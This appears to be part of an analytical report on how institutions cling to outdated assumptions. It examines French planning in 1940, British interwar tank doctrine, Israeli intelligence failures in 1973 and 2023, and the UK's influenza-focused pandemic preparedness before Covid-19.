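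The historian Allport (2025) argues in *U.S. Strategists Keep Getting France's Defeat Wrong* that the Maginot Line channeled the German attack into Belgium, as its designers intended, so that the French army could meet it there. According to Allport, nobody had expected the forts to defeat Germany by themselves. Allport was objecting to a *New York Times* editorial that accused the American military of having a Maginot Line problem and claimed that the French had felt safe behind their forts and ignored tanks and aircraft.

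Other evidence suggests that the French army was not simply backward. Ng reports that France had about 4,100 tanks to Germany's 2,500, and that its best models had thicker armour and better guns. Louis-Guilhem Larchet, a French officer, points out in The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* that French troops won a tactical victory at Gembloux in Belgium in mid-May, when they could fight according to their doctrine. They had to give up the ground because the Germans had broken through at Sedan. The German army was also less modern than its reputation. Outside a small number of assault divisions, it moved on foot, by horse and by rail.

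Shuster blames the defeat on planning more than on doctrine. Gamelin had prepared for one German attack and had no other plan when a different one came, so outdated tactics only made a hopeless position worse. Larchet likewise thinks sending the reserves to Belgium was the fatal mistake. Before the Dyle and Breda plans, the reserves had been about 100 kilometres from Sedan, and Gamelin broke with his own doctrine when he moved them.

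They are right that Gamelin put his best troops in the wrong place, but "hopeless" seems too strong. An army can recover from being in the wrong place if it has time to move. If the Germans had waited five days at the Meuse, as the French expected, they would have met a much stronger defence. But a full army in reserve near Reims might have contained even a quick crossing. French commanders badly misjudged the Germans' speed, and Gamelin had left very little margin for that error.

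The expectation of a long war was more accurate. Germany did lose a long war to enemies with more men and factories, and Larchet notes that France finished it among the victors. The Allied planners were roughly right about how Germany could be beaten, but they wrongly assumed that France could stay in the war long enough to take part in the build-up.

The evidence suggests that the French army was anchored, by the four conditions set out at the start of this report. Gamelin's instructions from September 1939 record its expectation of an attack through Belgium. Doumenc's explanation about the river crossing came after the defeat and could be an excuse, but it fits the army's own crossing procedures, which already called for heavy artillery, and the unhurried movement of reserves on 11 May.

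The French had evidence against both points. In a 1938 staff exercise, General André-Gaston Prételat estimated that a German force could reach the Meuse through the Ardennes in 60 hours, which is roughly how long Guderian took. In September 1939, German tanks reached the outskirts of Warsaw within about a week. French officers could reply that Poland had a long front and few fortifications, but Prételat's exercise concerned their own front. Shuster cites the historian Ernest May, who found that French intelligence had gathered many clues to an attack through the Ardennes but that nobody had put them together. The captured German papers pointed to Belgium instead, so the clues were less clear at the time than they seem in hindsight.

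Plans did not change enough to restore the margin. The 1936 manual kept the old system of command, and in March 1940 Gamelin moved his reserve further from the centre.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Gamelin had political and military reasons to defend Belgium that did not depend on where he expected the main attack, so anchoring explains only part of that choice. France was also unlucky. German vehicles jammed the Ardennes roads for miles, and Campbell and McIntyre think French aircraft and tanks could have exploited this had they been able to communicate. But neither politics nor luck explains why commanders expected the Germans to wait for their guns, so the case for anchoring is stronger for the speed of the crossing than for the direction of the attack.

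### Britain's bet on fast tanks

British tank enthusiasts shared the French fear of another slow and bloody war, but drew the opposite conclusion. J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known of them, argued in the 1920s that formations almost entirely of tanks could drive around an enemy and paralyse his headquarters, with infantry and artillery arriving later to occupy the ground. Both men thought a tank's speed would protect it from anti-tank guns, and that slower troops would only hold it back.

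The previous section outlined Kuo's argument that innovation can weaken an overstretched army, which he later published in *Dangerous Changes* (Kuo, 2022). In the earlier draft, he called the combination of growing commitments and shrinking resources a "wicked mismatch". He expected an army in that position to favour radical proposals, read weak evidence hopefully and rush their testing.

Between the wars, the British army had to police an empire that covered a quarter of the world's land, with a force that had fallen from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years of the armistice. In 1919 the cabinet told the services to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. The government kept renewing this "Ten Year Rule" until 1932, so the assumed war was always at least ten years away. Tanks appealed to an army in this position because their advocates promised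 they would win great wars, put down colonial revolts and save money.

The army tested the idea and got discouraging results:

| Exercise | What the tank force had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Capture high ground from an infantry division and a horsed cavalry brigade | The infantry marched overnight and got there first |
| 1928 | Defeat the same division, now with some tanks and extra artillery | Stalemate |
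| 1934 | Break through an unmechanised division within three days and destroy its supply and command centres | The defenders blocked the force's retreat with mines and anti-tank guns and defeated it |

The enthusiasts found reasons to discount each result. Liddell Hart complained that umpires used flags to represent anti-tank guns, and that flags were cheap whereas real guns were expensive. After the 1934 exercise, the Royal Tank Corps blamed the commander, George Lindsay, who had wanted tanks to work within a division of all arms. His defeat strengthened Percy Hobart, who wanted tanks to fight almost alone. The complaints had some basis, since the director of the 1928 exercises admitted designing them to expose the force's limitations, and the army could not afford enough suitable vehicles. Poor tests were a reason to run better ones before reorganising, but the army instead reduced the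 share of supporting troops in the armoured division during the late 1930s. The last prewar version had one infantry battalion, whereas four later became standard.

Germany had the same technology and used it more cautiously. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks. But the army had one main task, fighting in Europe, and from 1933 it had plenty of money. German officers considered a small, elite mobile army and a guerrilla defence, and rejected both. They kept the combined infantry and artillery methods of 1918 and used engines and radios to speed them up.

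### What happened in the desert

German and British armoured forces fought in North Africa from early 1941, and the British started almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery. They still failed twice to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk, in May and June 1941. They succeeded that winter only with heavy tank losses, then lost the port in June 1942 after the Battle of Gazala.

Kuo traces many of these losses to a recurring pattern. General Erwin Rommel, the German commander, drew British tanks towards hidden anti-tank guns and saved his own tanks for weaker targets. British artillery could have suppressed those guns, but it was often too far back, and its crews had no standard way of supporting fast-moving tanks. Infantry commanders had come to rely on tanks for protection. During the winter offensive of 1941 they refused to advance until the tank battle had begun, so the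 army had to scatter its tanks to guard the infantry.

Results improved from July 1942, when the British began returning to older methods. At Alam Halfa, the last big German attack of that summer, they hid tanks and anti-tank guns in the folds of a ridge and opened fire when the Germans were within 300 yards. They then spent almost two months rehearsing infantry, artillery and tanks together. The Second Battle of El Alamein began in October with a bombardment in the style of 1918. General Bernard Montgomery had predicted that the battle would last 10 to 12 days and had told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. It lasted 12 days, and his army suffered 13,110 casualties.

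The British army's performance improved as it reversed its innovation, which supports Kuo's argument. Rommel was in command for most of the period, so his skill alone can't explain the change. But at about the same time, in 1942, the British also received better tanks and more powerful anti-tank guns, and Rommel ran short of fuel at the end of a long supply line. Kuo acknowledges that his comparison with Germany is also limited, because his theory predicts harm under a wicked mismatch but not whether an army in Germany's position will innovate well. The German case shows that a more careful process was possible with the same technology, but only the British case tests the theory directly.

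The British army meets the first three conditions for anchoring quite clearly. It stated its faith in independent tank brigades in official pamphlets in 1929 and 1931. Its own exercises and its experience of German anti-tank weapons in the First World War were evidence against this view, but it kept reducing the supporting troops. The fourth condition is harder to judge because a lack of money made both the experiments and the tanks worse. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, since Germany also had few tanks to experiment with before the mid-1930s and reached a different conclusion.

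An institution can be as slow to correct a new forecast as to drop an old assumption that has stopped being true. The British tank officers correctly saw that engines would speed up war, but they held on to an exaggerated estimate of what speed alone could do. That estimate was less than twenty years old when the war began, and no battle had ever confirmed it.

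## Why did Israel's assumptions about warning fail in 1973 and again in 2023?

Israel's army depended on warning time even more than the French army had in 1940. Most of its soldiers were reservists, so a small regular force had to hold the borders while the rest collected their equipment and drove to the front. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked before the reserves could get there. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza overran the army's border outposts, even though its intelligence officers had been holding conferences about the 1973 failure for decades.

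### The Concept and the promise of 48 hours

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in June 1967. Israeli Military Intelligence believed that Egypt wanted Sinai back but could not yet fight for it. Israelis later called this reasoning the Concept. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the 1973 war, it consisted of two assumptions: that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only alongside Egypt.

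The Concept rested on reliable information about Egyptian thinking, and for several years events seemed to confirm it. In 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat decided on a more limited war. His troops would seize part of Sinai, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, in the hope of starting negotiations over the rest. Egypt already had the weapons for that. Military Intelligence missed the change and kept watching for long-range aircraft to arrive.

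In its plans, the army also assumed it would have about 48 hours between a warning and an attack, enough to call up the reserves in an orderly way. Major-General Eli Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, had assured the army that his warning would come in time. In principle, this promise protected Israel against a mistake in the Concept, because even an unexpected attack would meet a mobilised army. But the same analysts were responsible for both forecasting and warning. If they were wrongly sure that Egypt would not attack, they would take its preparations for something else and fail to warn the army in time.

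At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira warned that the enemy would attack at 6 p.m. The attack began at about 2 p.m., so the army had nine and a half hours' warning, roughly a fifth of what it had planned for. Its leaders needed some of that time to decide what to do. Prime Minister Golda Meir began meeting the defence minister and the generals at 8.05, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, when less than six hours remained. She decided to mobilise all the reserves, but the call-up was rushed and did not follow the planned order. Israel eventually pushed back the Egyptian and Syrian armies, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died in the 19-day war.

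### False alarms before the war

Military Intelligence had been right about earlier scares. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarises a meeting at which Zeira put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero". The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted the estimate but wanted preparations because Sadat could do illogical things. Meir told her cabinet that war wasn't logical and shouldn't happen, "but it might". Sadat then put off his plans, and the ceasefire held.

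In April 1973, Zeira told ministers of reports that Egypt and Syria might start a war within a month, as The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* describes. In the usual account, the army went on a costly alert, codenamed Blue-White, and called up some reserves, although Zeira doubted that war was coming. No attack came, and JNS's *Golda Meir* argues that this strengthened the belief that Egypt and Syria were too afraid of Israel to attack, and that Military Intelligence dismissed the warning signs in September as more false alarms.

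*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes much of this story. It uses minutes from the time to argue that Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that the army had called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade. The leaders were worried about the arrival in Egypt of Mirage jets from Libya and Hunter jets from Iraq, which met the Concept's condition for an attack. The government ordered the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer, then ignored that order when the signs appeared. If this is right, the spring alert did less to discredit later warnings than most accounts claim, and the failure is harder to excuse, because Israeli leaders had already recognised that the Concept no longer ruled out a war.

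Some discounting after a false alarm is reasonable. Suppose an analyst thinks that a certain kind of military build-up leads to war either half the time or a tenth of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The analyst should give the first build-up a 30 per cent chance of leading to war. If it passes quietly, the chance for the next one falls to 24 per cent, and after three quiet build-ups to 16 per cent. That is still far too high to ignore, though it may be too low to justify calling up the whole reserve each time. The calculation also assumes that the build-ups are alike, but Syria had about 850 tanks near the Golan Heights in the autumn of 1973, compared with 250 in the spring.

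### The last two weeks

King Hussein of Jordan came to Israel secretly in late September and warned Meir of a coming attack. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, nevertheless accepted Military Intelligence's view that there was no danger of war, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014). Military Intelligence attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of Israel, which had shot down 13 Syrian aircraft that month. Meir asked whether Egypt might keep Israel busy while Syria attacked on the Golan. The BESA Center (2020), an Israeli research institute, reports that she was told, without any supporting facts, that Syria's president knew his limitations because he knew Israel was much stronger.

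Military Intelligence thought Egypt was conducting an exercise. The Egyptian press had announced one for 1 to 7 October, and Elazar later testified that Egypt had held such drills before. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov wrote two reports arguing that the exercise disguised preparations for an assault, according to Jones and Pinfold (2025) in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*. The head of intelligence in his command believed in the Concept and disregarded the warning. Another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning of a Syrian attack, according to Keinon in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

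On the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Zeira found this troubling. Ynet quotes him offering three explanations the next day: the Soviets feared an Israeli attack, they feared an Arab one, or they had fallen out with their allies. He still called the likelihood of war "low and even lower than low". Elazar put the regular army on high alert that day but did not call up the reserves. He told Meir that he had no proof either way, and *'Wrong assessments'* in The Australian Jewish News reports that her advisers expected better indications if an attack was coming.

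At 4.45 that afternoon, Military Intelligence received an urgent message explaining why the Soviets were leaving, according to The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*. The attack was about 21 hours away, but the army still did not mobilise. Overnight Zvi Zamir, head of Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency, met an Egyptian agent in London. He reported by telegram that both armies would attack on Saturday "towards evening", which finally persuaded the government.

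### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission, led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, published its first report in April 1974. It gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: analysts clung to the Concept after it had become obsolete, Zeira had no grounds for promising a timely warning, and his staff explained away many reports that should have alarmed them. Military Intelligence was also the only body that produced assessments for the government, so ministers had no second opinion.

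The commission also found faults that had little to do with forecasting. It said Elazar should have asked for a partial call-up at the start of the week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The army had no detailed plan for its regular forces alone to stop an all-out attack on both fronts, because it had relied completely on getting a warning. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* adds that Elazar and Dayan overestimated how well those forces could hold out until the reserves arrived.

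The final report found that Northern Command, which faced Syria, had expected trouble, warned headquarters and strengthened its forces, according to JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released*. The Syrian attack therefore surprised it less than the Egyptian attack surprised Southern Command. Some officers acted on the warning signs at the time, so hindsight can't be the only reason the signs look alarming now.

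The commission recommended removing Zeira, his research chief Arye Shalev, and Elazar. It found that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he received, and it praised Meir for mobilising on the last morning. JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report* reported that many Israelis considered Elazar a scapegoat.

### Did one officer cause the surprise?

The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph puts much more of the blame on Zeira personally. Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, the "special means of collection", and only Zeira could order their use. He kept them switched off except for a few hours, because he did not want to risk exposing them for an attack he considered unlikely. Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, used declassified documents to show that other leaders were misinformed about whether the devices were working, and so took the lack of any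 alarm from them as evidence that Egypt was not preparing to attack.

If Elazar believed the devices were on, he could reasonably be reassured by their silence, and his mistake would have come more from false information than from attachment to an old assumption. In a later book, reviewed in INSS's *Sudden Attack*, Bar-Joseph argues that warning failures often begin with deliberate acts by intelligence chiefs.

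Zeira's motives remain uncertain. A psychological study by Bar-Joseph and Arie Kruglanski suggested that he had little tolerance for ambiguity, but Bar-Joseph calls his behaviour "a mystery", according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, questions whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors and whether the devices were likely to have given a useful warning. They picked up nothing special during the few hours they operated.

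Bar-Joseph's evidence weakens the institutional explanation for the last few days before the war, especially for the people Zeira advised. It explains less about the years before. Zeira had held his post for only a year and had inherited the Concept from a research department that Shalev had run since 1967. The army had never written a detailed plan for fighting without warning, so Zeira could not have withheld one. The army was also badly organised, regardless of who held Zeira's post, because it let one officer make the forecast, promise the warning and control the devices that could prove him wrong.

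American intelligence made the same mistake. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes an official review that found the evidence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and the conclusions plainly wrong. American analysts relied heavily on the Israeli assessment, so their error is weak evidence that Zeira's character mattered little.

There is strong evidence that the 1973 case meets the first three of the four conditions for anchoring set out earlier. Minutes record the assumptions, contrary evidence had reached the leadership, and neither the plans nor the call-up changed enough to allow for a warning shorter than 48 hours. Zeira's conduct is a serious alternative explanation for the delay in mobilising, but it does little to explain why Israel had no plan for a shorter warning.

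### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the Gaza Strip, launched its attack at about 6.30 a.m. Its fighters broke through the border fence in at least 60 places. About 1,200 people died in Israel over the next few days, and the attackers abducted 251, by Jones and Pinfold's count.

The Israeli army published the first findings of its own inquiry on 27 February 2025. It admitted that it had been unprepared for a large surprise attack and had seen Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, as a pragmatist, according to FDD's *'IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians'* (2025). After an 11-day war in May 2021, the army had publicly concluded that it had hurt Hamas badly and that its new underground barrier had almost ended infiltration. DW reports that the inquiry found Hamas had considered carrying out its attack plan during that war.

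Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, published separate findings that March (Michigan Public, 2025). The agency said it had expected any major attack to come from militias on several fronts at once, and had overestimated the strength of the Gaza barrier. It also blamed a policy of keeping Hamas calm, which had let Qatari money into Gaza and given the group time to build up its forces.

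Military Intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022. It named the document Jericho Wall and dismissed it as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. During the summer of 2023, young women conscripts who watched the border through cameras saw Hamas fighters practising attacks on mock border posts and tanks. According to Jones and Pinfold, officers took this for routine training, and a senior intelligence officer in Southern Command dismissed the conscripts' reports as alarmist.

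Because the army was confident in the barrier, it kept fewer troops behind it, as Ynet reports from the inquiry. When the attack came, two battalions were guarding the Gaza border and 32 were in the West Bank, according to figures that Jones and Pinfold cite. The army had also prepared its troops at the Paga outpost, where 18 soldiers died fighting inside or nearby, mainly for disturbances along the fence and hardly at all for a large raid, according to Ynet's *IDF probe*.

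The first signs of an imminent attack appeared at about 9 p.m. on 6 October 2023, when dozens of Israeli SIM cards came into use inside Gaza and Hamas fighters entered tunnels. The Jewish Chronicle's *First Israeli report into Oct 7 published* puts this nine and a half hours before the attack and says the army made no plans to stop one. The army also had nine and a half hours in 1973, when Zeira's call gave a date and an hour and the government mobilised. In 2023 the signs were ambiguous, and officers who thought a large attack unrealistic had little reason to put the army on alert on a holiday night.

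### Why did studying 1973 not prevent 2023?

After 1973, Israel tried to improve its forecasts. Other agencies gained their own analysts, and Military Intelligence set up a department to argue against its prevailing view. That department was still operating in 2023. The 1973 failure also made analysts more suspicious of good news. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to open peace talks, Military Intelligence thought the visit might be a deception.

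These reforms could make a warning more likely, but they could not help a force that had no plan for an attack without warning. Gershon Hacohen, a retired Israeli general, made a similar point three years before the Hamas attack. His essay *The Yom Kippur War* (The Algemeiner, 2020) argued that blaming the intelligence service had reassured the army that it had found the fault, while commanders neglected their own failure to understand what kind of war was coming. Another version of the essay, *Not by intelligence failure alone*, warned that such a failure could happen again. Hacohen did not predict an attack from Gaza, and Israeli generals have issued many warnings, but he wrote too early for hindsight about 2023 to have shaped his argument.

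Officers may also have thought that the lessons of 1973 applied to wars with states. The army considered Hamas a secondary threat and concentrated on Iran and its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. Few people outside the army imagined a full-scale assault from Gaza either. The producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller about undercover soldiers, had rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas stormed the fence.

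The quiet spring of 1973 also seemed to confirm that Egypt would not attack, and the 2021 war seemed to confirm that Hamas was afraid to. Both enemies had a reason to encourage the mistake. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), an army investigation after the 1973 war found that Egypt and Syria had deliberately supplied false reports that they were afraid. Jones and Pinfold think Hamas probably did something similar by saying what it knew Israeli eavesdroppers expected to hear.

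Jones and Pinfold attribute the 2023 failure mainly to politics. They argue that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu preferred to contain Hamas because a divided Palestinian leadership made a Palestinian state less likely, and that the intelligence agencies deferred to this policy. Netanyahu denies having had this strategy. The evidence is mostly press reporting, and Jones and Pinfold found no sign that political leaders ever saw the Jericho Wall plan. Senior officers also believed that Hamas wanted calm, so it is hard to tell whether the policy shaped that belief or the belief made the policy look safe. The failure was political if ministers knew that a large attack was possible and accepted the risk, but anchoring is a better explanation if they thought it impossible.

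The error was also broader in 2023. In 1973 Military Intelligence had a fairly accurate picture of Egyptian and Syrian forces and misjudged mainly whether and when they would attack. In 2023 it also underestimated what Hamas could do, expecting small raids. Elazar had at least put his regular troops on high alert the day before the 1973 attack, while in 2023 the outposts near Gaza were short of soldiers because of the holiday.

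TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that an expert committee reviewed the army's later inquiries and called the failure systemic and long-standing. The committee found that units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack but had not become more alert. But the army can't investigate the prime minister, and Israel has had no equivalent of the Agranat Commission for 2023. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that three years after the attack, politicians were still arguing over who should appoint the members of such a commission. Until an independent inquiry examines the government's records, the case for anchoring in 2023 will be weaker on the fourth condition than the case for 1973.

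The army closed its own inquiries into the October 7 attack in October 2026. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, honoured a warrant officer in signals intelligence who had warned that Hamas was ready for a large surprise assault. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that the army now builds its strategy around readiness for a surprise war, and that Zamir wants a larger force for wider margins. A larger force would depend less on warning, but Israel would have to pay for it in quiet years too.

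## How did the United Kingdom come to prepare for the wrong pandemic?

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the United Kingdom was well prepared for a pandemic. The Global Health Security Index, an international ranking, placed it second in the world for preparedness and first for rapid response to an epidemic. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, and by June 2023 official figures put UK deaths involving the disease above 225,000. *Module 1*, the first report by the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

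### One scenario for every pandemic

From 2005, the government's risk assessments described an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. Officials could not write a plan for every disaster, so they grouped similar risks and described each group with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains that this was meant to be a challenging but plausible version of the risk. It had to be likely enough to plan for, which in 2014 and 2016 meant at least a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, and it had to represent the harm that other events in the group might do. A 2010 review of the response to swine flu recorded unease that people would read the scenario as a prediction, which officials did not intend.

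Infectious disease had two of these scenarios:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | New infectious disease other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 other casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 other casualties |

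Covid-19's death toll was between those of the two scenarios. Even with lockdowns and vaccines, it killed a little over a quarter as many people as would have died in the 2019 influenza scenario, and more than a thousand times as many as in the other scenario.

The low figures came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 people worldwide. In 2013, expert advisers told the Department of Health that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that they could not estimate its impact. The department still used SARS as its only model. SARS killed almost one in ten known patients, but infection without symptoms was not widespread, so health workers could find most carriers. The 2019 scenario therefore assumed that basic contact tracing would control an outbreak. Neither scenario described a new virus that spread as widely as influenza but that contact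 tracing might still slow.

The assessments also repeatedly claimed between 2008 and 2019 that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans by two public-health agencies. The Inquiry was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

### From a scenario to a strategy

The department published its influenza pandemic strategy in November 2011. This was still the only UK-wide strategy for a pandemic when Covid-19 arrived, and officials believed they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases. Its authors assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die. For the 2020 population, that gives:

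67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The strategy aimed to "cope with", rather than prevent, 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. According to the strategy, a new virus would almost certainly spread through the country whatever anyone did, and the government could not rely on local measures to buy time. This was an assumption about tempo, because it meant that the government would have no useful time between the virus's arrival and a national epidemic. The government planned to encourage healthy people to carry on with their lives, take basic precautions and follow its advice voluntarily.

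Planners who accept this assumption have little reason to build a mass testing system, since finding infected people achieves little if the virus will reach everyone anyway. Duncan Selbie, who ran the national agency Public Health England, told the inquiry that it planned for a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease, which it called "large scale". It would test for surveillance and research, but it never planned mass testing or mass contact tracing. A new programme for such diseases gave England eight specialist beds for airborne infections. The health department paused a study of East Asian quarantine methods and had not resumed it by 2020. The Treasury had no plan for a lockdown either. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no western treasury had planned for an entire population to stay at home for months.

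A small testing and tracing system can also make the original assumption look correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outbreak starts with 10 cases and doubles every four days, and an agency can test and trace up to 300 cases. The agency is overwhelmed after about 20 days, and officials conclude that nobody could have contained the virus. If tracing had no effect on the spread, a system ten times as large would last only 13 days longer. If tracing lengthened the doubling time to eight days, the small system would last 39 days and the large one 66. The case for mass testing therefore depends on how much it slows the disease, which the 2011 strategy never examined.

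Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. Hancock had been in the job for about 18 months when the pandemic began and had not replaced the strategy, so he had an interest in blaming what he inherited. But Professor Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He thought the country had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was still sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

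Ministers virtually abandoned the strategy in early 2020. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that they then improvised the lockdown, with no guidelines on when to impose one and no clear idea of what it would achieve.

### What the exercises found

Officials had evidence against the doctrine before they adopted it. In 2003, participants in an exercise on SARS stressed the importance of contact tracing and quarantine. Two years later, the Health Protection Agency reported that basic measures such as these had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine, a treatment or a rapid test.

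In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease deadlier than Covid-19 that was first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and it produced neither the briefing paper nor the comparison.

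That October, more than 950 people from government, the health services and local agencies took part in Exercise Cygnus. They spent three days responding to an influenza pandemic that had already reached its seventh week, so they had no chance to practise stopping it. The official report found that the country's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic, which means the planners were not ready for influenza either.

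Alice had tested the response to a small coronavirus outbreak, and Cygnus the response to a huge influenza outbreak. Nobody at the department or Public Health England compared the two and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

In February 2017, a ministerial committee of the National Security Council agreed that the government should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to follow up, but its work plan left out all three points. The committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the contingency plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, the government had still not finished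 acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from the Cygnus pandemic exercise.

Yellowhammer explains only part of this delay, because the board had already missed its first deadline in early 2018. Two ministers argued that Yellowhammer had helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff for it and could move them to the pandemic response, and it had also learned more about its supply chains.

### Was it groupthink?

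Nine witnesses and one professional institute blamed groupthink for at least part of the country's lack of preparation. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed that it was part of the cause. The inquiry found that officials wrongly believed that the country was well prepared and that planning for influenza would be enough for any pandemic. It also found that they had failed to consider in advance how well measures such as quarantine might work. But it acknowledged that "groupthink" only describes an outcome, and that the causes of that outcome still need explaining.

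The best evidence concerns how the government used its scientific committees. Professor Peter Horby, who chaired the advisory group on new respiratory viruses, said the health department largely set its agenda and did not expect it to look further. Professor Wendy Barclay, a member, said the group had no time to consider the unexpected, and that she had assumed other committees were discussing whatever hers was not. The chair of the vaccination committee said that, as far as he knew, the department had never asked it to consider pandemics other than influenza. Experts who each answer a narrow question can miss the same danger without anyone suppressing a doubt, so this evidence fits the account of divided work in *Architectural Innovation* better than it fits Janis's theory of groupthink.

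Some people did voice doubts. Professor Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the national risk assessment fairly well to plan for handling emergencies, but unevenly to plan for preventing them. He made similar points to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and said he had begun to feel like a broken record. Two witnesses rejected the groupthink explanation outright. One of them, Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public-health structures, said that the weaknesses in the country's pandemic response were already well known. If he is right, the government mainly failed to act on criticism, and its experts agreed with one another less than the word "groupthink" implies. Several of the witnesses who used the word had been in charge at the time, so an explanation that spreads the blame was convenient for them.

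### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea prepared differently after its MERS outbreak in 2015. It added spare beds for isolating patients and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. It detected its first Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and soon began isolating people who might be contagious. Taiwan, which had changed its plans after SARS, scaled up testing, quarantined people who might have been exposed, and restricted international travel early.

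Britain had no deaths from SARS, and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than planners had expected. An official review called the response to swine flu "proportionate and effective" but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public-health staff. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought the episode had given the government a false sense of security. British officials could read about what SARS and MERS had done elsewhere, but their own recent experience led them to believe that their plans worked.

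The comparison with South Korea and Taiwan is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because witnesses picked them for doing well in 2020, not for being typical of countries that had been through SARS or MERS. Both countries also used several measures at once, so it is hard to say how much their testing systems contributed. The inquiry said only that there may be lessons to learn from them.

### Was influenza a reasonable bet?

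The planners had good reasons to worry most about influenza. Officials put the chance of a pandemic in any year at 3 per cent, based on three in the twentieth century, all caused by influenza. Experts throughout the West considered it the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepts that it remains the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments, said the government could not reasonably plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

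That last claim is hard to accept, given the information officials had before 2020. The advisers gave their caveat about new diseases in 2013. In 2018 the World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS among its research priorities and added "Disease X", a name for an unknown pathogen that could cause the next pandemic. It was therefore unwise to assume that a new disease would cause about 200 deaths, even though a coronavirus pandemic was not likely in any given year.

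The inquiry's claim that investing in mass testing would plainly have been worthwhile is more open to the charge of hindsight, because it rests on the damage that Covid-19 did, which nobody could have known beforehand. A rough calculation can at least avoid assuming that anyone knew when a pandemic would come. Government spending because of Covid-19 will probably exceed £376 billion. If a testing system could have saved a tenth of that in any pandemic, and the chance of one is 3 per cent a year, the expected saving is about £1.1 billion a year, not counting lives saved. A system that cost less than that each year would have been worth buying in 2015. However, the one-tenth figure is a guess, and officials in 2015 had no estimate of what a lockdown would cost because they had not planned for one.

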